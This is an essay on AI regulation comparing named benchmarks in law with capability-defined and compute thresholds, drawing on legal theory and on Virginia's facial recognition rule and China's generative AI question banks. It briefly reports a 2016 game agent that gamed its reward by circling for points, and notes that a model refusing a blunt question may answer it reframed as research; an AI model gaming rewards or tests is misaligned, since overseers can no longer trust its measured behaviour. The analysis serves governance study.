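# Naming specific benchmarks in AI law versus defining thresholds by capability

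## Tests, capabilities and thresholds in AI rules

Governments that regulate the most advanced AI models do so largely because of what those models might enable people to do, such as build a weapon or break into a computer network. Such a rule needs a threshold above which the developer must test more, protect the model better or report to an authority. Drafters can set the threshold by naming a test and a score, by describing the dangerous ability and letting specialists work out how to test for it, or by referring to a test that an outside body maintains. AI companies face the same choice when they write safety frameworks, their published policies on which model abilities call for which safeguards.

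A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A well-known example, cited in the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Evaluation is a broader term for any procedure for finding out what a model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, name benchmarking and red-teaming as the two most common approaches. In red-teaming, subject experts probe a model at length, following a less fixed script. Evaluations also include trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help.

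A model's score on any test can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through better prompts, access to tools or extra training. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50 percent on the hardest tier of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Its successor o1-high scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1-high by giving GPT-4o a small amount of further training in reasoning, and o1-high also spends longer on each question. If that is right, tests of GPT-4o as it stood would have badly underrated what the same underlying model could do.

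A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force. It may be a test score, a developer's annual revenue or the amount of computing used to develop a model. A capability threshold is a trigger that describes a level of ability in words. Operationalizing a capability threshold means turning that description into concrete tests and scores.

### One concern at five levels of precision

Take the fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A drafter could write it into a rule in any of these forms:

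1. The concern itself: the duty applies to any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. The skills involved: the rule lists what the novice would need help with, for instance planning the work, obtaining materials and finding out why a laboratory procedure has failed.
3. A type of evaluation: the rule calls for a controlled trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.
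4. A named question set: the rule identifies one particular collection of questions on laboratory troubleshooting.
5. A score under a fixed protocol: the duty begins when the model answers, say, 60 percent of that collection correctly, with ten attempts per question, web search switched on and its refusals of dangerous questions switched off.

The figures in the last item are invented, but lawmakers have already used wording close to the first item's. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI statute, defines catastrophic risk partly by "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, used the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts".

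Each step down the list moves a decision from the assessor to the drafter. Under the broadest wording, an assessor has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help counts, and what to compare the model with. The California legislature answered part of that last question by excluding information that anyone could find publicly in much the same form. The narrowest wording leaves the assessor almost nothing to decide, so two competent testers should reach the same answer. But it covers less of what worried the drafter. A model that scores 59 percent could still be very helpful in the laboratory, while one that scores 61 percent could be useless there.

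Even after choosing a type of evaluation, it is hard to settle on a specific question set, because a single ability usually has several rival tests. Heim and Koessler point to three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. They add that it is especially hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a poor result may reflect a poor test or weak elicitation.

Nobody can measure the concern in its broadest form directly, so whatever the rule's wording, someone eventually has to choose questions, run them and decide what result is worrying. The two sides therefore agree, in effect, that specific tests and scores should exist. They disagree about which level belongs in the text of the rule, where a change may need a legislature or a formal agency decision, and which levels belong in documents that assessors can revise more easily.

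### Three jobs for a threshold

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all thresholds alike, when a threshold can do three different jobs.

One job of a test or threshold in an AI rule is to decide who is covered. A developer wants to know early whether it is covered, preferably before it spends money on training, and a regulator wants an answer it can check easily. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions every year and to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A mistake at this stage is usually tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly covered has to file some reports and do some testing.

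Thresholds also determine which safeguards a model requires. Mistakes matter much more here than in deciding which models the rules cover, since a threshold that misses a dangerous model may allow its release, and one that catches a harmless model may impose expensive and unnecessary security. Heim and Koessler argue that crude indicators of risk should trigger only light, provisional duties, while more burdensome and definitive duties can rest on indicators that track risk more closely. On that principle, the case for assessing what a model can do is much stronger for safeguards than for coverage.

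The remaining use of tests is to prove compliance. A developer that has complied with a rule may still need to show it to an outsider, who will want to know which test the developer ran, on which version of the model, and how it elicited the model's capabilities. A named test with a fixed protocol is attractive here because both sides can rerun it, but a developer that knows the test also has a reason to prepare for it.

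The best choice may therefore depend on the purpose, and a drafter could sensibly use a simple number for coverage, a description of a capability for safeguards and a named protocol for proof. Other fields already divide these tasks in a similar way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level and investigates further only if it has. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess the systemic risks of their services.

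### Training compute as a first filter

Legislators have mostly avoided using either tests or descriptions of ability to decide what a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, calls training compute by far the most common measure for thresholds in existing AI policy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would occupy some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks.

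The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Such a model is classed as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as at 27 July 2026, still has that number. California set its threshold at 10^26 operations and included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Both thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, rather than its capabilities or its results on a named benchmark.

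The EU compute figure is, however, a proxy for capability. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Article 51 provides for assessors to judge them with "indicators and benchmarks" that it does not name. A model above the compute figure is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) has since published six outside studies on classifying models under the Act, one of which proposes a way to identify high impact capabilities.

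The technical reason for counting operations, even if ability is what matters, comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute and data. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

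The practical advantages of compute thresholds are easier to defend. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Firms that rent out computing power can help a regulator check the figure without seeing the model's inner workings. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, SB 53's author argued that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score and keep the capability.

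A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year, because better data and training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If that requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a threshold T that initially matched some level of ability must drop to T/g^t after t years to keep matching it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. If Ho's best guess is right, a regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 to 10^23 within two years. At the ends of his interval, the new threshold would be 2.5 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^21. These are more than two orders of magnitude apart, so the regulator would not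 know how far to lower the threshold.

Growth in spending has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about seventeen months. Ordinary models follow, and Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models above 10^26 will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

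For this reason *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a certain ability must lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one who wants to monitor the most advanced models must raise it. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run.

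Revising the compute threshold cannot fix every weakness, because developers have also changed where they use compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1-high took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training, so total training compute would barely have reflected the jump in its scores. Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a small one to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its compute. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The chief concern of *Beyond Training* (2026) is that a model gains ability after release when it works longer on each question, and a count of training operations does not include this gain.

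Few specialists have abandoned compute thresholds because of these weaknesses. *Beyond Training* treats them as a useful pre-screen, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that, if legislators use them at all, they work best as an inexpensive first screen for developers that may deserve a closer look. That seems right. A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but somebody still has to decide how to examine them and which results should lead to which safeguards.

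There are three main positions on how AI rules should set thresholds. Some would write the test and the score into the rule, so that developers and regulators know the threshold in advance. Others would define the capability in words and leave the tests to assessors, who can replace a test once models become too capable for it. A third group would have the rule refer to a test or a technical standard (a published specification from a standards body) and rely on the outside body that maintains it to keep it current.

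## Rules and standards in legal theory

Legal theorists have long debated a more general form of this choice, between rules and standards. A rule is a law whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, such as a speed limit. A standard is a law whose content someone settles when applying it to a case, such as a duty to drive reasonably. (Technical standards are something else.) A statute that names a question set and a triggering score is a rule. A statute that covers any model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon is a standard, because an assessor decides what "serious help" means when evaluating a particular model.

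Lawyers usually associate rules with certainty and standards with flexibility. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) focuses on cost. Under a rule, the lawmaker works out once, in advance, what the law should require in given circumstances. Under a standard, each firm does some of this work when it decides how to act, and officials do it again when they judge the result. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to follow and enforce. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often people will have to apply the law.

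A firm is also more likely to comply with a rule if it can cheaply find out what the rule requires, whereas a firm subject to a standard has to guess what an official will decide later. If the law only describes a capability, a developer that must choose its security spending months before release has to make that kind of guess.

### How many models make a rule worthwhile?

Suppose writing a named test into a rule costs 100 units of money, and applying it costs 1 per model. A standard costs 10 to write, because the drafters need to agree only on a description, but each assessment costs 6, because specialists must choose tests and argue over the results. For n models, the rule costs 100 + n and the standard costs 10 + 6n, so the two cost the same at 18 models.

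| Models assessed | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 40 |
| 18 | 118 | 118 |
| 50 | 150 | 310 |

This assumes that the rule lasts. If models outgrow the named test every six months, the regulator pays the 100 again each time and needs 18 models every half-year, or 36 a year, to break even. That assumes the standard also has to be rewritten each time. If its wording survives, the half-yearly figure rises towards 20. A rule that stayed useful for five years would need fewer than four models a year. Legislatures often take much longer than six months to amend a law, and in the meantime an outdated rule leads to more mistakes, though it adds no drafting costs.

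It is unclear whether frontier AI produces enough models to make a rule cheaper than a standard. With the few that had passed 10^26 operations in 2025, or the ten or twenty that the EU's advisers had in mind, the standard is probably cheaper. But Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 averages roughly 40 new models a year, or 20 every six months, which is just above the break-even point. Most of them would arrive late in the period, so under these hypothetical costs a regulator would do better to start with a standard and adopt a rule some years later.

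However, counting models may understate how often the law is applied. Kaplow's argument concerns applications by anyone, and a developer may want to check where its model stands several times during training. If it checks each model five times, and each check costs as much as a full assessment, four models in a half-year amount to 20 applications.

Earlier decisions have the opposite effect. Once an assessor has decided that a certain kind of trial demonstrates serious help, the next assessor can start from that decision, and the standard begins to work like a rule. Kaplow's survey *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) includes this effect of precedent. If the cost of applying the standard fell from 6 to 2 after the first ten models, the break-even point would move from 18 models to 50. But the progress that makes a named test useless can do the same to a precedent, so a regulator should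 not count on the full saving.

### The cost of wrong answers

So far the arithmetic covers only the cost of reaching a decision, as though every decision were correct. Colin Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, also counted the cost of wrong decisions. Diver's example was a US regulation that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after turning 60. Diver supposed that the aim was for pilots to retire once the risk of accidents outweighed the cost of finding and training replacements.

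Diver compared the age limit for pilots with two alternatives. One would ban any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and the other would use tables listing every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Diver judged the rules by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is highly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" rule comes close to the policymaker's aim, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. The counterparts for AI are a single benchmark score, a capability described in words, and a battery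 of tests with a cut-off for each combination of results.

Adding exceptions to a strict rule tends to bring back the difficulty the rule was meant to avoid. If the regulator exempts robust sixty-year-olds, it has to define "robust", and processing the exemption requests may take as much effort as applying a vague standard would have. The EU's compute presumption creates similar work, since every provider that tries to rebut it needs an individual assessment.

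Transparency also depends on the audience. Diver notes that the vague wording "unreasonable risk" would be as clear as the age limit if everyone in aviation understood it to mean "over sixty". The specialists who test frontier models could in principle come to share a meaning for "serious help". Diver suggests testing for shared meaning by giving hypothetical cases to a random sample of the people a rule addresses and measuring how often their answers agree with one another and with the answers the drafter wanted.

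An overinclusive rule covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and an underinclusive one misses cases that it should cover. A rule based on a single score will often do both. These errors can easily outweigh the savings in the invented example, where the rule saves 5 per model. Suppose the named test misjudges one model in twenty that an assessor would have judged correctly, and each mistake costs 100. The expected loss of 5 per model cancels the saving, so the rule never recovers the cost of writing it, however many models there are. If the assessors make the extra mistakes instead, the rule saves 10 per model and pays for itself after nine.

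The case for a standard therefore depends on assessors being more accurate than the test they would replace. Diver did not assume they would be, because vague wording invites misinterpretation. But making a rule more transparent may only "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication".

Diver expected agencies with many small cases to prefer transparent rules. Of four US agencies Diver studied, the one responsible for mine safety had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. Where misclassification has serious consequences, Diver expected flexible or intricate wording. Licensing decisions often belong in this group because they are infrequent, have high stakes and require officials to predict future conduct. Deciding which safeguards a new model needs before release looks more like licensing than like fining a mine operator. However,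 Diver favoured transparent wording for offences that are easy to conceal, and a developer can conceal the results of its internal tests.

Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is, two questions that are easy to confuse. The age limit and the medical tables are both rules, but the age limit is crude and the tables are detailed. Much of the criticism that rules catch the wrong cases is really about crude rules. Requiring several tests instead of one would be more expensive but would probably produce fewer errors. The more detailed rule might also be harder to evade, since Kaplow observes that people may devise schemes to get around simple commands.

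### Proxies that stop working

A rule can also fit its purpose well when lawmakers adopt it and badly a few years later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes its title from AI research, where developers often train a system on a measurable proxy for what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an agent to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles to collect bonus items, and it never finished the course. Legal rules similarly rely on proxies, and the article uses "governance misspecification" for cases where those proxies fail to serve the rules' purpose.

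One of its examples is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted to end a dispute over home taping by letting consumers copy music, with royalties included in the price of digital recording equipment. Legislators expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and they wrote a detailed definition around them that excluded music stored on computer hard drives. The tape recorders never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device because it copied files from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

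A party bound by a rule may deliberately look for gaps in it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they did not count as being in orbit. The two countries closed the gap only in 1979. An AI developer that knows which benchmark a law names has a similar opportunity.

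Broad wording can fail too. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the law criminalizes sharing a password with a partner or breaking company policy by looking at social media at work. Before courts narrowed the phrase, prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy.

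The two American statutes failed in different ways. Judges could repair the vague phrase, though slowly and with some harm to the people prosecuted in the meantime. They could do little with the precise definition, which plainly excluded the Rio music player. A benchmark score in a statute would be like that definition of a digital recording, because if the test stopped tracking the danger, a court could hardly substitute another. A capability description may also be a poor proxy for danger. For instance, a law about models that help novices would miss a model whose main danger was the help it gave to experts. But an assessor would have some room to interpret the description in light of its purpose.

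The article recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing and updating rules often, and stating each rule's purpose in its text. A statement of purpose is easy to add, even to a rule that names a specific benchmark.

### Can principles be more certain than rules?

Kaplow and Diver treat clarity as an advantage of precise rules. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite accepts this only for conduct that is simple and stable. He argues that principles, which are standards stated in very general terms, give more certainty than precise rules when conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved. Lawmakers tend to respond to each loophole with another rule, and the combined effect of the rules becomes harder to predict than the effect of any single one.

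In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found that nursing home inspectors did not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards, and that pursuing reliability in one part of the law could make the whole less reliable. For example, suppose a code contains 500 perfectly clear items, and each inspector has time to check 50 of them at random. Two inspectors of the same home will check only five of the same items on average, so they may reach quite different verdicts without either making a mistake.

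Frontier AI fits Braithwaite's description because it is complex, changes quickly and involves a great deal of money. The nursing-home evidence applies less well. A computer can run every question in every named test, so inspectors' limited time matters less, although getting a model's best performance on each test still takes skilled people. Officials could still publish specific tests, since Braithwaite prefers to govern complex conduct with a binding principle supplemented by non-binding rules. In an AI law, the statute would define the capability and the regulator would publish a list of tests as guidance. A developer whose model stayed below the listed scores could usually expect no further duties, but it could not rely on the list if other evidence showed that the model was dangerous.

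### When the regulator knows less than the developer

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the debate over rules and standards to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. Their options range from a broad principle, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, to a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol, which amounts to a named test. The right level of specificity can differ between requirements and change over time.

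"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that policymakers begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, along with some rules. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Over time, the approach should probably become more rule-based.

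This advice rests on seven assumptions. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can handle some legal uncertainty, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. Finally, it assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. The reasons for starting with principles also weaken as scientists come to understand a risk, testing practices settle and regulators gain expertise, which could happen years earlier for one capability than for another.

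The assumption about judging adequacy is perhaps the weakest, because judging also takes knowledge. In his comparison, Kaplow assumes that regulators can obtain the information they need at some cost, either before or after firms act. But frontier AI developers hold much of that information. For example, a developer knows how far extra elicitation raised its model's scores and which tests it ran but left out of its report.

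This ignorance makes both approaches more expensive, so it does not by itself favour either one. A regulator writing a rule has to learn which test tracks the danger, and a regulator applying a standard has to check evidence that the developer selected. If the difficulty of finding a good test doubles the cost of writing the rule, from 100 to 200, the break-even point rises from 18 models to 38. If instead checking the developer's evidence doubles the cost of each assessment under the standard, from 6 to 12, the break-even point falls to just over 8. If both costs double, it is a little over 17, almost where it started.

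The choice between a rule and a standard affects whom the regulator depends on. While writing a rule, officials can consult universities, rival firms and their own specialists. When they apply a standard, much of their evidence comes from the firm whose model is in question, which has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. A weak or sympathetic regulator can also give way to firms more easily under a standard. According to a UK government research paper, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches* (2018), people generally regard rules as more effective in limiting regulators' discretion. But officials learn more about each model by assessing it case by case than by seeing only whether it passed a named test.

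In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Cristie Ford (2010) concluded that principles-based regulation is risky without an effective regulatory presence, but still opposed a rush to more detailed rules and considered principles the more viable approach. Broad principles for frontier AI would thus need close oversight and expert staff, and a government that adopted the principles before it had either would run the risk Ford described. Until it had the staff, a named benchmark would at least give its officials something they could check, even if it was often wrong.

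## The case for naming the test in the rule

Supporters of named tests argue that an official who isn't an expert can check the result, and that the tests are fairer to firms because everyone can read the threshold before it applies to anyone.

Suppose a law attaches extra security duties to any model that answers 60 percent of a named question set correctly under a fixed protocol. A developer can test a half-trained model, see a score of 48 percent, and retest every few weeks. By the time it decides whether to release the model, it knows whether the duties apply and has had some months to budget for them. If the law instead used wording such as "serious help to a novice", the developer would have to guess whether the duties apply, and a wrong guess could mean withdrawing a product that customers already use.

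This uncertainty probably costs small firms the most. A large company can pay lawyers and biosecurity specialists to argue about what counts as "serious help", and can spread the expense over many products. A start-up that adapts someone else's model may have only engineers, who can run a published test without legal advice. Naming a test helps such firms most when the test is a set of questions that a computer can mark, and much less when it is a controlled trial with human volunteers, which is expensive for anyone.

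A fixed test also lets outsiders repeat the measurement and compare firms. Ayobami (2025) worries in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that one laboratory could halt a release because of its assessment while another, using its own metrics, judges a very similar model safe. Ayobami blames terms such as "significant uplift", which each company interprets for itself, and wants regulators to standardize thresholds and benchmarks.

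Bank regulation offers a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the economic scenarios for their own stress tests. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, labelled baseline, adverse and severely adverse. Banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses, but they could no longer choose to test themselves against a mild recession. An AI rule that fixed only the questions would leave developers more room to influence the result than banks have, because elicitation can change a model's score by tens of points. The rule would also have to fix the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts.

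A common test can also protect a careful firm from its competitors. As Ayobami points out, version 2.1 of Anthropic's safety framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same capability threshold without them. A firm has less reason to reserve that option if the law holds its rivals to the same test.

### Virginia's 98 percent rule

Virginia's legislature put a named test into its law on police use of facial recognition. In 2021 it barred campus police from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it. A 2022 act allowed state, local and campus police to use it for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person.

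The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* contains the rule for campus police. The state's purchasing division could approve a product only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, had evaluated it in its "Face Recognition Vendor Test". The algorithm also needed "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report, and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* applied the same clause to the State Police.

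NIST ran the test, so neither the vendor nor the police could substitute an easier one. If an algorithm fell short, the division could not approve it and the police could not lawfully use it. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) lists the approved algorithms by developer and version, for example clearviewai-001 from Clearview AI. A police chief could check the list without knowing anything about biometric statistics, and could ask for a review if an algorithm was missing.

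A true positive is a correct match between two photographs of the same person, so 98 percent means that the algorithm misses no more than two such matches in a hundred. Because a system that declared every pair of photographs a match would score 100 percent, the figure also needs a limit on false matches, which the statute left to the conditions of NIST's test.

The legislature also left officials to interpret words such as "relevant" and "minimal". The Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* objected that a high score on a single dataset was enough under the statute, and warned of the possible effects on people of color. The purchasing division's 2025 directive went further than the statute, requiring 98 percent on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one evaluation, or on three in its one-to-many evaluation.

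One-to-one tests measure how well an algorithm can tell whether two photographs show the same person, while one-to-many tests measure how well it can find a face in a collection. Police need one-to-many searches to identify a stranger, yet an algorithm could qualify on one-to-one results alone. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 would be excellent for checking passports, but it would produce about ten false matches in a search of a million photographs.

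Even lawyers could misread the rule. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, written to train prosecutors and police, describes the requirement as 98 percent "across all demographic groups". The statute did not require 98 percent for each group. An algorithm that scored 99 percent overall and 97 percent for one group would fail under the summary but could pass under the statute if officials considered the gap minimal.

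NIST then renamed the test, which had become the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation by the time Virginia State Police (2024) cited results from August 2023. The legislature did not update the statute, and the purchasing division still used the old name in June 2025. Officials evidently treated the two names as the same test, so the change caused no visible trouble. A change in the test's difficulty would have been more serious, because the 98 percent requirement would have become easier or harder to meet.

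Software updates posed a more practical problem. The State Police reported that their vendor's algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, but a NIST result applies only to the version tested. The purchasing division told police to confirm with the vendor that they were running the version that had met the threshold. AI developers also revise models after release, so a rule that names a benchmark must specify when a revised model needs a new test.

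Few police departments used the Virginia rule. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, three of 154 departments admitted using it. Two had withheld reports to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Most of the others said they had not used it because they lacked the money or had never considered it, and only a handful blamed the state's policy and reporting requirements.

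The 2022 act expired on July 1, 2026, and the 2021 restriction on campus police returned. Virginia's experience shows that a legislature can write a test and a score into law, and that an agency can administer the rule by reading another body's results. There were so few users that it offers almost no evidence on whether the test prevented mistaken identifications.

### China's question banks

China has a much larger system. Its regulators require companies to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public, and Digital Policy Alert counted 796 completed filings by 28 February 2026. That is more than forty times the break-even point of 18 models in the earlier invented example, so a numerical rule is probably worth the effort of writing it.

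The numbers appear in a national technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, from inciting subversion of state power to disclosing trade secrets. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and draw at least 1,000 questions for each assessment. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does.

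Two separate question banks test refusals. One holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. From samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The assessor records each item as compliant or non-compliant.

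These requirements fix the size of the test and the pass mark but leave the questions to the developer. The developer must include at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. It can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes and make any of the questions easy or difficult, so two companies that both report 92 percent may have passed very different tests. China's rule therefore lacks much of the comparability that supporters expect from a named test.

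A pass mark also leaves some uncertainty for models close to it. Suppose that, in the long run, 89 percent of a model's answers are acceptable. On a sample of 1,000 questions from a very large bank, the model would average 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of about 10, and would reach the pass mark of 900 roughly one time in six. A developer that could draw four separate samples and report only the best result would have a slightly better than even chance of passing. A careful drafter would limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report them all.

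The companies run these tests themselves. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article on the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that developers may also choose an outside agency, though industry insiders reported that almost none did. The technical standard is only "recommended", but it may become binding in practice because companies submit their question sets and other documents when they apply to release a model. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often want more than the published figures. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

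Meeting the published numbers does not guarantee approval either. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, companies must give officials test accounts before release, and nobody has published what the officials test. If a model does not satisfy them, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes several times. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes a Hangzhou company that failed its first audit. An employee said "the reason wasn't very clear", and the company had to ask its peers for advice.

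In both Virginia and China, officials asked for more than the published number, which weakens the argument that named tests give firms certainty. A firm can plan around a named score only if the score settles the matter. If officials may raise it or add a private test, the firm knows only the minimum it must do and has to guess the rest. Supporters of named tests could answer that a legislature could correct this administrative fault by making the published score sufficient, but they would then have to defend the score when it was wrong.

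The Chinese numbers also cover only what officials already knew how to measure. According to Bit Wise, the technical standard's forerunner, TC260-003 (in translation, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), advised developers to watch for long-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but gave no further detail, and the 2024 draft dropped the reference. The question banks test whether a model gives forbidden answers, so they reveal little about whether it could perform a dangerous task.

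### Why facial recognition is an easier case

A facial recognition test resembles the job the police want done. The testers already know whether two photographs show the same person, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. The resemblance has limits, because fair results also depend on trained examiners and sound investigative practice, as police were reminded in the Virginia directive. A general-purpose model has no single job for a test to imitate. Whether it could help someone make a weapon depends on the user's skill and on many steps outside the conversation, most of which no question set reproduces.

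A facial recognition vendor's interests also differ from those of a developer whose model is tested for dangerous capabilities. The vendor needs a high score to sell to the police, so it submits its best algorithm and weak elicitation is not a concern. The developer benefits from a low score because a high one triggers duties, so it has reason to stop searching for better prompts once the model is safely below the threshold.

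Progress also affects the two kinds of threshold differently. Virginia's test sets a minimum quality for facial recognition, so it still serves its purpose if every algorithm eventually reaches 99 percent. But if every new language model exceeds a score meant to identify the dangerous ones, the rule covers them all and no longer helps a regulator decide which to examine.

### Does a score predict later behaviour?

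*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky et al., 2025) objects to regulation by benchmark altogether. It notes that lawmakers in many countries want to assess models before release and expect benchmarks to work like the crash tests that cars must pass. It argues that a test can support regulation only if a causal theory connects its result with what happens later, and that no such theory exists for current AI models.

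Car makers have a theory that lets them draw conclusions from one test about many crashes that nobody has staged. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a crash at 40 kilometres an hour involves about half the energy of one at 56. Engineers also understand how a car's frame absorbs that energy, so they can reasonably expect a design that protects its occupants at 56 to protect them in a similar crash at 40.

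A language model learns statistical patterns from its training data, and researchers cannot yet derive its answer to a new question from its answers to old ones. The Chinese tests, for example, pose their questions directly and do not require testers to try to trick the model. A model that refuses a blunt question might answer the same question presented as academic research, and a passing score would not reveal this weakness. Bit Wise gives an invented example of this, but adds that Chinese chatbots in practice resist such simple tricks and that companies also monitor conversations.

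*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, or are trained on its questions, regulators can infer less about their abilities from their scores. A regulator could then approve a system whose abilities and risks differ from those its score implies.

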